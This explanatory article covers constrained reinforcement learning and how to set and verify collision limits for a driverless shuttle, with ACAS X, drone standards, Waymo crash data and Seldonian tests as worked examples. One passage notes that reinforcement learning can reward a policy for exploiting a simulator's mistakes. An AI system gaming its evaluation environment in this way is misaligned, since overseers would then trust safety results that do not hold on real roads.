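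The multiplier may take a long time to settle, because the policy responds slowly to the penalty. It keeps rising for as long as costs exceed 25, even if they are already falling fast, so it overshoots, makes the shuttle too cautious, and then falls too far. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) found that these swings cause violations during training. To reduce them, it adds two terms from control engineering to the multiplier, one for the size of the current excess and another for how quickly the cost is changing. However, *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between this method and an ordinary Lagrangian one, even after much tuning.

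Before each update, constrained policy optimisation estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then picks the most rewarding change that it expects to meet the limit, without using a running penalty. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that methods of this family need a lot of computation and warn that their approximations can hurt performance. In the *GUARD* (2023) benchmark, these methods kept rewards high by sacrificing safety, especially with complicated robots, and Lagrangian methods were the safest.

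*CRAX* gives more recent results for eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. A method passed a task if the average cost of its finished policies was below 25.

| Method | How it handles cost | Tasks within the limit | Tasks on which it earned the most reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjustable multiplier | 96% | 2 |
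| PPOPID | Multiplier with the extra control terms | 79% | 1 |
| FOCOPS | Small policy changes that respect the limit | 83% | 6 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows while the limit is broken | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 25% | 1 |

PPO is a standard algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning, and its plain Lagrangian version met the limit on 23 of the 24 tasks. It rarely earned the most reward, but this may partly reflect its settings. On one task, changing a training setting unrelated to safety raised its reward from between 25 and 34 to about 81.

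A policy's passing means only that its average cost was below the limit. Constrained training tends to produce policies with costs very close to the limit, and sometimes slightly above it, so designers should train to a somewhat stricter limit than the one they have to meet.

### When the data contain no collisions

Suppose the shuttle's designers use PPO-Lagrangian with a cost of 1 for each trip that ends in a collision. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) sets up its comparison runs similarly, updating the multiplier from the average yes-or-no cost of newly finished episodes. With batches of 1,000 trips, a policy exactly at the shuttle's limit would collide in about one batch in 400. In the other 399, the measured cost is zero, so the multiplier falls.

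How fast the multiplier falls depends on how the software updates it. Under the formula above, each empty batch lowers it by only $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ times $\kappa$. But some programs, including the one in *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), use an optimiser called Adam, which scales each step relative to the size of recent ones, so a series of identical tiny decreases becomes a series of full-sized steps. A multiplier that starts at 1 and moves in steps of 0.01 would reach zero after about 100 batches, probably before the first collision, and the constraint would then have no effect on training.

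A dangerous policy can easily go unnoticed. If the shuttle collides once in 10,000 trips, which is 40 times the limit, about 90 per cent of batches still contain no collision.

Fixing the multiplier at a high value would not help. The algorithm learns which actions are dangerous from the costs it has recorded. If these are all zero, it estimates a cost of zero for every action, so the penalty is zero however large the multiplier is. Constrained policy optimisation has the same weakness because it estimates costs from the same data.

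A single collision in a batch gives an estimated rate of 1 in 1,000, which is 400 times the limit, and a batch of this size cannot give an estimate between zero and that. To measure the rate to within about 10 per cent, the designers would need around 100 collisions, which would take 40 million trips if the policy's collision rate were at the limit. Each trip has 18,000 steps, and *CRAX* reaches about a million steps per second on its fastest tasks. At that speed, a single update of the multiplier would take more than eight days, and a realistic traffic simulator would be much slower.

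Better formulas for the multiplier cannot supply the missing data either. *CSPO* (2026) describes augmented Lagrangian methods, which start to penalise cost before it reaches the limit. This safety margin is $\lambda/\rho$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier and $\rho$ is a setting that needs careful tuning. The margin is therefore zero when the multiplier is zero. Another common adjustment smooths the multiplier's response, but according to *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this smoothing acts only after the average cost has exceeded the limit.

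### Ways to restore the signal

The designers could count a surrogate event, such as passing within half a metre of a pedestrian at speed. If one in 1,000 of these near misses ends in a collision, the limit becomes 2.5 near misses per 1,000 trips, which is common enough to measure every few batches. However, training can change this ratio, just as it can change the share of collisions that are fatal. The shuttle might learn to pass at 51 centimetres, or avoid harmless near misses while still making the errors that lead to collisions.

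A learned danger score can serve as the surrogate. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* updates the multiplier using the sum of the excess cost and a score from a model that interprets images. If no collisions occur, only a score above its reference level can raise the multiplier. The reference level then becomes the working limit, although no regulator chose it.

*TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) learns a score for every step from labels that mark only whole runs as safe or unsafe. It performed nearly as well as PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true costs. But it learns from examples of unsafe runs, and Low and Kumar required only 90 per cent of runs to be safe.

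Deliberately simulating dangerous cases keeps the focus on real collisions. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van on one real trip in 10,000, and all the shuttle's collisions happen in this situation. If the designers simulate it on every trip and raise the limit to match the added danger, the limit becomes 0.025 collisions per simulated trip. A batch of 1,000 trips at the limit would then contain about 25 collisions, enough for the multiplier to work properly. The general technique, importance sampling, makes some cases more common and weights each result by its real probability divided by its simulated probability.

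These weights can be wrong. If children run out on one trip in 2,000, a policy trained to the 0.025 limit would cause five times as many collisions as intended. The method also misses any danger the designers did not simulate, and the most dangerous cases change as the policy improves. Müller and colleagues dealt with these changes for ships by searching for new failures throughout training, but their policies then reached their goals less often.

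A hard limit on actions prevents violations without waiting for the policy to learn from them. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains policies that decide how long a machine can wait before its next control signal. One version overrides any choice that a safety check predicts will cause a violation, so it has no hard violations by construction. A Lagrangian version only penalises such choices. On a simulated quadrotor drone, its violation rate was 35 per cent at its best and 59 per cent by the end of training. As with the masked ships, the override's guarantee depends on how reliable the check is.

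Reachability methods deal with states in which a collision has not happened but may already be unavoidable. Ganai and colleagues train a function $\phi(s)$ to estimate the probability that the system will ever break the constraint from state $s$. It is 1 if the state itself is a violation. Otherwise, it is the average of $\phi$ over the possible next states:

$$\phi(s) = \max\big\{\mathbf{1}[s \text{ is unsafe}],\ \mathbb{E}[\phi(s')]\big\}$$

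The algorithm can therefore learn about the seconds before a collision from a single recorded one. The method maximises reward where a violation-free policy exists. Where none exists, it minimises further violations and returns to safety if it can. This suits a shuttle that is already too close to a pedestrian to stop in time, because a cost limit alone does not specify what to do in that state.

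Among unpredictable pedestrians, however, almost every state carries some risk, so a requirement of zero violations would apply in almost no states. The function's training data must also include collisions, since it could fit collision-free data by estimating zero everywhere. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related method that uses a separate multiplier for each state and solved problems with fixed obstacles. Because pedestrians move, the shuttle's training would combine reachability with simulated dangerous cases.

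### Tuning an aircraft collision avoidance system

Aviation engineers avoided the vanishing signal by calculating the probability of a collision instead of waiting for one to occur. Large airliners worldwide carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS projects both flight paths forward in straight lines and applies many handwritten rules. These rules interact in ways that are hard to predict, and a revision with only a few changes took nearly six years. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how engineers developed the successor to TCAS, ACAS X.

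ACAS X models an encounter as a Markov decision process. For vertical manoeuvres, the state consists of the height difference between the aircraft, their two vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until they are horizontally close. The model includes random accelerations and delays in the pilot's response. The engineers assigned a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. They assigned smaller penalties to alerts and added further penalties for strengthening or reversing them.

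A computer finds the best advisory for every state by dynamic programming. It starts at the end of the encounter, where it knows the costs, and works backwards:

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected cost of giving advisory $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally. The aircraft carries a table of these values, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

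The calculation is related to reinforcement learning, but the system does not learn from trial and error. If an advisory leaves a one-in-a-million chance of a near collision, the calculation gives that outcome exactly that weight, even if no simulated aircraft has ever come close to another. But the engineers must know the probabilities, and there must be few enough states to list. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, note that deep reinforcement learning would remove the need to divide the state into a grid, but call such techniques "often brittle". The shuttle has too many pedestrians, vehicles and obstacles around it to list every state in a table.

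ACAS X's optimisation uses costs that engineers chose and contains no limit on risk. The limits came from a separate requirement that ACAS X match or beat TCAS on every metric. The engineers computed a logic table, simulated both systems, adjusted the costs where ACAS X did worse, and started again. They were adjusting by hand what the multiplier adjusts automatically, and doing so for many limits at once. The process took nine versions and fifteen months. The table compares the first and last versions with TCAS.

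| Measure | First version | Ninth version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | Lower | 59% lower |
| All alerts | Fewer | 59% fewer |
| Disruptive climb and descend alerts | More | 28% fewer |
| Reversed alerts | Nearly five times as many | 65% or 68% fewer |
| Alerts to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |
| Strengthened alerts | Not reported | 6% more |

In one simulated encounter, the first version reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite, which amounts to a hard limit on actions. To reduce disruptive alerts, they added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds.

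Holland and colleagues give the fall in all alerts as 59 per cent in their abstract and summary table, but 50 per cent in the text. The higher figure is more likely to be correct, because they also report falls of 62 per cent for major airlines, 64 per cent for regional airlines and 52 per cent for business jets, and any average of these must be at least 52 per cent.

The final version of ACAS X broke the rule about matching TCAS on every metric, because it strengthened alerts slightly more often. Holland and colleagues explain that ACAS X starts with the mildest safe advice and strengthens it if necessary, whereas TCAS often starts with a stronger instruction and weakens it later. That is a good reason for an exception, but making one also shows that the engineers treated the rule as a target they could relax.

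The final risk ratio was 1.48 per cent, compared with 3.60 for TCAS. All nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS, so the engineers could focus mostly on making the alerts acceptable to pilots and controllers. More than half of the remaining risk, 0.81 of the 1.48 percentage points, came from near collisions that the system caused. The engineers examined these more closely than the near collisions it failed to prevent.

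Regulators have since accepted ACAS X. Katz and colleagues report that development included 279 scripted encounters in flight and a nine-month trial in normal operations, which led to more changes. Some requirements, such as suppressing advice to descend near the ground, did not fit the Markov decision process, so the system adds costs for them when it looks up an advisory. TCAS performed as intended when a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, and Katz and colleagues cite the accident as a reason to extend ACAS X to helicopters.

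### Risk ratio limits for drones

The ASTM standard F3442/F3442M-20 for small drones sets a maximum risk ratio of 0.30 for encounters with crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, about 20 times the figure for ACAS X. In *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023) asked whether a drone meeting this standard would be as safe as human pilots who keep watch for each other. In simulations of the poorest visibility in which pilots may usually fly by sight, two crewed aircraft had a risk ratio of 0.004 to 0.24, depending on how well the pilots searched the sky.

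The pilots therefore did better than the drone limit even at their worst. But near misses are a surrogate for collisions, and a near miss is much less likely to be a collision when one of the aircraft is small. Underhill and colleagues multiply each risk ratio by the chance that a near miss is an actual collision:

$$\text{drone: } 0.30 \times (0.0006 \text{ to } 0.001) = 0.00018 \text{ to } 0.0003$$

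$$\text{crewed aircraft: } (0.004 \text{ to } 0.24) \times 0.025 = 0.0001 \text{ to } 0.006$$

They conclude that the standard makes drones at least as safe as crewed aircraft are to each other. This is probably right, although the ranges do not quite establish it. A drone at the limit could be up to three times as dangerous as the best simulated pilots, but those pilots perform better than real ones would because the simulation gives them the exact position and speed of any aircraft they spot.

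A risk ratio also depends on which encounters the testers include. In *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026) tested two fixed geometric rules, rather than learned policies, for Amazon's delivery drones. The first steers the drone directly away from the point where the other aircraft is expected to pass. The second steers it away from a geometric plane that contains the aircraft's likely positions, to allow for the camera's poor estimate of distance. Over 10,000 simulated encounters, the risk ratio was 8.27 per cent for the first rule and 3.47 per cent for the second.

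Balloons accounted for 566 of the 980 collisions that would have happened without any manoeuvre, and both rules avoided all but one of them. Without the balloons, the risk ratios rise to about 19 and 8 per cent. When Callari and colleagues halved the vertical room for manoeuvre, the ranking reversed, with 8.8 per cent for steering away from the point and 12.7 per cent for steering away from the plane. A regulator who sets a risk ratio therefore also needs to specify the mix of traffic and the room to manoeuvre. These figures count penetrations of a small zone around the drone, so they are not directly comparable with ASTM's 0.30, which applies to near misses.

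### Limits that no policy can meet

If the lowest achievable cost is 30 and the limit is 25, the multiplier rises at every update without converging. The penalty eventually outweighs the reward, and training then only minimises cost. Some programs cap the multiplier, which prevents very large values, but the policy still exceeds the limit.

A shuttle can always meet its collision limit by staying in the depot. The designers should therefore add a minimum level of service, such as completing 95 per cent of scheduled trips, so that they can tell whether a useful policy exists. They can then train a policy to minimise collisions while providing that service. If even this policy exceeds the limit, changing the multiplier will not help, and they need a slower timetable, a different route or better sensors. If those fail, the company should either not run the service or ask whoever set the limit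 to reconsider it. Engineers should not quietly raise $d$ until training succeeds, because they do not have the authority to change the limit.

### Limits that change after training

Regulators may tighten a limit, and a growing fleet may need a lower rate per trip. To avoid retraining the policy each time the limit changes, the designers can include the limit in the state and vary it during training. They need a suitable multiplier for each limit. They also need evidence that the policy meets every limit they intend to use, because a policy trained on limits from 10 to 50 may not behave sensibly at 1.

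*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) considers thresholds that are unknown and may change. Its algorithm collects noisy readings of the threshold as it acts and averages the recent ones. It then adds or subtracts a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as readings accumulate. The pessimistic version assumes the stricter end of the range and gives up some reward, while the optimistic version explores more and risks more violations. Zuo and He prove a bound on total violation over $T$ episodes that grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$. With 100 times as many episodes, the bound on average violation per episode falls to about a tenth.

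This makes sense for a physical threshold, such as the highest safe dose of a new drug, but is less suitable for a legal one. Zuo and He give the example of a vehicle entering a country with different traffic laws, but the vehicle should look up those laws rather than infer them by driving.

### Harm during training

The cost limit normally applies to the finished policy, and early versions may exceed it thousands of times. This harms nobody in a simulator, but when a shuttle learns on real roads, nearby pedestrians need protection starting with its first trip.

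The algorithm in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning using Entropy Regularizer* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2026) keeps the probability of entering an unsafe state below a limit $p$ in each training episode, with high confidence. It estimates what each action will do and adds a margin for error to the risk. If it finds no policy that meets the limit with this margin, it uses a baseline policy already known to be safe. If designers can identify the states that the system must pass through before reaching an unsafe state, they can enforce the baseline only in those states and let the algorithm explore elsewhere.

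In every state, the method requires at least one action whose immediate risk is no more than $p$ divided by the maximum number of steps. For the shuttle, that is the average limit per step calculated earlier, about $1.4 \times 10^{-10}$. The algorithm can't rely on its own estimates until the margin for error is similarly small, which by the paper's formula would take hundreds of billions of observations of each common situation. Until then, the shuttle would follow its baseline policy. The company should therefore explore in a simulator and put only finished policies on the road.

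## Showing that the limit is met, and revising it

Before the shuttle carries passengers on public roads, the company has to show that the finished policy meets its limit there as well as in the simulator. The simplest evidence is a long period of driving without a collision. With a limit this low, that period is so long that the company will also need simulations, and it then has to show that the simulator is accurate.

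### The rule of three

Suppose that collisions happen at random, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of driving for $n$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. A tester who accepts a test error probability $\varepsilon$ of 5 per cent can rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The boundary is where

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

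Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero events in $n$ hours support, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate below about $3/n$.

To support the EU footnote's $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, the company would need 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 100 shuttles, each running ten hours a day, would take about 82 years to drive that many hours. If the fleet's true death rate were exactly the EU figure, it would cause three deaths on average in that time. Supporting the driving policy's own limit of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ collisions per hour would require 600,000 hours without a collision, which would take the same fleet about 1.6 years.

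The test also fails many policies that meet the limit. A policy with half the permitted collision rate has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 600,000 hours without a collision, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74 per cent chance. The company could plan from the start for a test that tolerates one collision, but that test would take about 950,000 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made the general argument, with aviation's $10^{-9}$ as their main example. They asked what a tester with no prior opinion of a program should believe after it has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. The probability that it survives another $t$ hours is

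$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of failing before it has run for that long again. To have even odds of another billion hours without failure, the tester must first see the program run for a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

A tester who already had good reason to trust the program would need less testing. The developers' past success gives only weak reason for trust. If a development method has met its reliability target in all $n$ earlier projects, and the tester had no opinion of the method beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the chance that the next project misses its target is still about 8 per cent.

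Finding and fixing faults also gets slower. In test records from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so those that remain are rarer. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the shuttle company cannot simply carry over its collision-free hours when it updates the policy.

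Littlewood and Strigini still consider $10^{-9}$ a reasonable target. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They object that nobody can demonstrate that rate for complex software before the software is in use.

### What driverless crash records show

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes less driving. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

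| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

At the human rate, Waymo's vehicles would have had about 58 crashes with a serious or fatal injury. Waymo reports 55 fewer, or about three. With three crashes over that distance, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.029 per million miles. This is a seventh of the human rate, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

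The same record could not confirm the EU footnote's figure. If the vehicles averaged 20 mph, they drove for about 13.6 million hours, less than half the hours the rule of three requires even with no deaths. Waymo's table also counts deaths together with serious injuries. The mileage includes driving before and after software changes, so it does not test any single version.

The figures for human drivers include drunk and distracted drivers, whereas the UN standard refers to a competent and careful driver. Waymo explains that it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody records how far they drive, but it uses a model of such a driver to assess collision avoidance before release.

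People also fail to report many crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for "any reported injury" by assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74 per cent, instead of 82.

It is harder to know how far the results extend to other roads. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concerns that the vehicles use only mapped urban roads and that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners, although outsiders can repeat the main calculations from public crash reports. The human rate of crashes with any reported injury also differs between cities, at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a limit of "as safe as a human driver" permits over three times as many of these crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

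### Three ways to need less driving

Ciuffo and colleagues describe three ways for a manufacturer to estimate the remaining risk from flaws in a vehicle's design, rather than from broken hardware or attacks. They recommend combining the results with qualitative arguments because the methods are limited in scope.

**Weighted scenarios.** Engineers simulate many versions of each traffic scenario and weight the results by how often the scenario occurs in reality. If scenario $i$ occurs $f_i$ times per hour and ends in a collision with probability $p_i$, the overall rate is

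$$\sum_i f_i\,p_i$$

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the shuttle once every ten hours, and the simulated chance of a collision is 2 in 100,000. This contributes $2 \times 10^{-6}$ collisions per hour. A child runs out from behind a parked van once every 5,000 hours, with a 1 per cent chance of a collision, which contributes another $2 \times 10^{-6}$. The total, $4 \times 10^{-6}$, is within the limit of $5 \times 10^{-6}$. But if children run out twice as often as assumed, the total is $6 \times 10^{-6}$, which exceeds the limit.

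The method therefore depends on a nearly complete list of scenarios, accurate frequencies, and realistic models of factors such as sensor noise. Ciuffo and colleagues point out that existing crash data are hard to break down to match a particular service, and that databases differ in how they record severity.

Engineers can instead run a new version of the software through complete recordings of past trips and count the collisions it would have had. The recordings contain the real mixture of traffic, so nobody has to estimate how often each scenario occurs. Engineers can also use replay to find near failures, then vary them in simulation.

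The other road users in a recording reacted to the old software, so if the new version brakes earlier, the cyclist behind it may ride straight through it. Replay is valid only if people would have behaved much as they did before, or if a good model predicts how they would have reacted. Even if no collisions occur in simulation, the company still needs 600,000 hours of recordings to support the claim that the shuttle meets its collision limit. It can reuse them for later versions, but engineers who fix every failure in the recordings will eventually have software tuned to those particular trips.

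**Splitting a failure into parts** uses only data from real driving. As in the earlier example of a vehicle with three sensors, engineers measure how often each part fails and multiply the probabilities, assuming the failures are independent.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why this assumption often fails for software, even when separate teams write the programs. Some situations are harder than others, and a situation that defeats one program will probably defeat the other. Suppose two programs each fail in 10 per cent of difficult situations and never in easy ones, and 1 per cent of situations are difficult. Each program fails in 1 situation in 1,000, so independence would give a joint failure rate of 1 in a million. The real rate is

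$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 10^{-4}$$

or 100 times higher. The engineers could measure the joint rate directly, but that requires as much driving as they were trying to avoid.

### When the model is wrong

Doubt about a model limits any claim that depends on it. Suppose that a simulation gives a collision rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the simulator is badly wrong and the true rate is $10^{-4}$. The expected rate is

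$$0.99 \times 10^{-9} + 0.01 \times 10^{-4} \approx 10^{-6}$$

This is 1,000 times the simulated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of error. Improving the simulated result to $10^{-12}$ would barely lower the average. The average also hides a 1 per cent chance that every shuttle in the fleet is dangerous, though most likely they are all extremely safe.

A little road testing helps a lot here. In a month, 100 shuttles can drive 30,000 hours. If the true rate were $10^{-4}$, they would have a 95 per cent chance of a collision in that time. A month without a collision reduces the chance of this error from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, and the expected rate to about $5 \times 10^{-8}$.

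Of course, the company doesn't know what the true rate would be if the simulator were wrong. A smaller error is harder to detect but also does less harm. If $q$ is the initial chance of error and the fleet then drives $n$ hours without a collision, the error adds at most about

$$\frac{q}{2.7\,n}$$

to the expected rate. With $q$ at 1 per cent and 30,000 hours, that is $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. Driving alone would take the same fleet 82 years to support $10^{-7}$ for any kind of event. (The comparison is rough, since one figure is an expected value and the other a 95 per cent limit.)

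The company now needs to justify choosing 1 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisit their earlier argument and note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the program that judges whether each run succeeded, because a fault in either could make a million simulated hours worthless.

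Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* examines a simplification in the simulations usually used to validate aircraft collision avoidance systems. Engineers simulate each encounter once with perfect instruments, then add a random altimeter error to the final height difference between the aircraft. In a real encounter, the error is present from the start and can change the system's advice. The system might, for instance, tell the higher aircraft to descend towards the lower one.

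Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, simulated four sets of 50,000 encounters with the error present throughout. The table shows how much the error raised the estimated probability of a near collision for TCAS and for ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X meant to replace TCAS.

| Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in climb or descent | 8.0% | 20% |
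| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

An increase of 63 per cent is much smaller than the 100,000-fold error in the example above. It also doesn't apply to air traffic as a whole, because the sets don't reflect how often each kind of encounter occurs. But the newer system's results changed much more than the older one's. Stroeve suggests this may be because engineers tuned ACAS Xa in simulations that contained the simplification, so its logic came to depend on that simplification.

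Reinforcement learning carries the same danger, since training rewards a policy for whatever works in the simulator, even if it works only because of the simulator's mistakes. Stroeve argues that approval tests should differ from those that guided the design. For the shuttle, a separate team could build the approval simulator, with its own model of how pedestrians behave. The choice of behaviour model probably matters most, because in Stroeve's simulations, differences in how pilots responded usually affected the risk more than altimeter errors did. In one case, a pilot who responded late caused a near collision that did not occur when the same pilot ignored the advice.

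### Algorithms that can return no solution

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, made the statistical test part of the training algorithm. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user states a constraint and an acceptable $\varepsilon$ (which they write as $\delta$), and the algorithm must satisfy

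$$\Pr\big(g(\pi) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

Here $g(\pi)$ is the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit. For the shuttle, it is the expected number of collisions per trip minus $d$. The probability is over the random sample of data, so if many companies ran the algorithm on different samples, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of them would receive a policy that breaks the limit.

The algorithm splits its data into two parts. It uses the first to find a policy that earns a high reward and looks likely to pass the test, then uses the second to calculate an upper confidence limit on $g(\pi)$. If that limit is zero or less, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found". The test must use separate data because the algorithm chose the policy partly for looking safe on the first part, so reusing that part would bias the test in the policy's favour.

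In one of the original experiments, Seldonian algorithms predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian university students from their entrance exams, with a limit on the difference between the average errors for men and women. Ordinary methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. In another experiment, a Seldonian algorithm adjusted insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes and was constrained not to make dangerously low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithms broke their constraints no more often than $\varepsilon$ allowed, but with little data they often returned no solution.

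The guarantee assumes that the data resemble the conditions of use. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, relaxed this assumption for cases where the mix of people changes after training and the user can describe the change. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) have since applied the approach to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*.

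For very rare events, the number of trips needed depends heavily on the statistical test. Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose method, would need about 240 billion collision-free trips to confirm the shuttle's limit of one collision in 400,000 trips. A test designed for yes-or-no events, which is the rule of three again, needs 1.2 million. The common $t$-test is too lenient and would pass the shuttle after two collision-free trips, because it estimates uncertainty from the variation in the data and those trips show none.

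Engineers who receive "no solution found" will want to adjust something and try again. If they test 20 policies that all slightly exceed the limit, using fresh data and an $\varepsilon$ of 5 per cent for each test, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. They can restore the guarantee by dividing $\varepsilon$ by the number of attempts they plan, but with 20 attempts, each collision-free test must be twice as long.

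Seldonian methods can also test a new policy on trips driven by an old one, by giving more weight to trips that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. This works badly over long trips, because the weight is found by multiplying the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at every step. If the new policy is 0.1 per cent more likely to choose each recorded action, the weight of an 18,000-step trip is about 65 million, and a few such trips would determine the result.

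### What the safety case should contain

The company brings all this evidence together in a safety case. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating high-risk AI, follows industries such as nuclear power in placing the burden of proof on the developer. Regulators would set the thresholds, and developers would have to show that their risks are below them.

The shuttle's safety case should give the published limit and each step of its conversion into $d$. For every test, it should give $\varepsilon$, the amount of data and the number of policies that failed before one passed. It should also include an estimate, with reasons, of the chance that the simulator is seriously wrong, since the final figure may depend more on this estimate than on any simulated result.

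Under the EU regulation, the approval authority checks the manufacturer's documents and runs its own tests on tracks and roads. Ciuffo and colleagues explain that approval means the authority accepts the residual risk for the vehicle's entry into service. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the vehicle's life.

Waymo also distinguishes approval from later evidence. It applies its own guidelines to decide whether each software release is ready, and uses a safety case to examine whether that process is sound. It uses crash statistics as a check afterwards, but does not treat them as proof that its vehicles are safe enough.

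### Monitoring in service

The company gets far more data from service on real roads than from any trial. EU manufacturers must notify the authorities without delay of collisions that cause an injury needing medical attention, serious damage or an airbag deployment. They have a month to report other problems they need to fix. Each year they must also show that the vehicles are performing in line with the assessment made before approval. The UN rules also require monitoring in service.

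The company needs to decide in advance how many collisions should trigger an investigation. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles whose policy is exactly at its limit would have about 1.5 collisions a month. If the company investigates whenever there are five or more in a month, such a fleet will trigger a false alarm about once in four years. If an update triples the collision rate, the company has nearly an even chance of noticing each month. Deaths are too rare to be useful for this purpose, because a fleet at the EU figure would have its first one after 2.7 years on average.

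Collision counts can also miss a serious fault. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall over software that could let its vehicles pass school buses stopped with red lights flashing. The filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query…*, so the problem would not have shown up in the company's crash rates.

Waymo said it had finished installing the corrected software by 17 November 2025. A year later, the US road safety regulator opened a query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports. The query is not a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March. But the case shows why an operator should count rule violations separately and test a repair as carefully as the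 original software.

Unexpected behaviour deserves investigation even when nobody is hurt. *Affirmative safety* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the *Challenger* space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen unexpected erosion in its rocket seals on earlier flights, all of which returned safely. Feynman argued that those safe returns did not guarantee the next flight would be safe, because nobody fully understood the erosion.

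### Who may change a limit

Only the public authority that sets a limit on deaths should change it. The company calculates the training limit $d$ from that figure using its own assumptions, and it should recalculate $d$ when service data contradict them. If one collision in 50 turns out to be fatal, instead of the assumed one in 100, the company has to halve $d$ to keep the same limit on deaths.

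| What happens | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions are deadlier than assumed | Lower $d$ and retrain | Company |
| Collisions are less deadly than assumed | Consider raising $d$ | Regulator, after checking the data |
| The company updates the software or adds a route | Keep the published limit and repeat the tests | Company, with approval where the law requires it |
| Collisions exceed the alarm level | Restrict or suspend the service and find the cause | Company or regulator |
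| Ordinary vehicles become safer | Reconsider the published limit | Regulator |
| No useful policy meets the limit | Change the service, or ask for a review | Regulator, if the limit is to change |

The company can safely tighten a limit by itself, but it profits from loosening one, so someone else should approve any loosening. The same applies to $\varepsilon$, so a company that cannot pass with $\varepsilon$ at 5 per cent should not raise it to 20 per cent after seeing the results.

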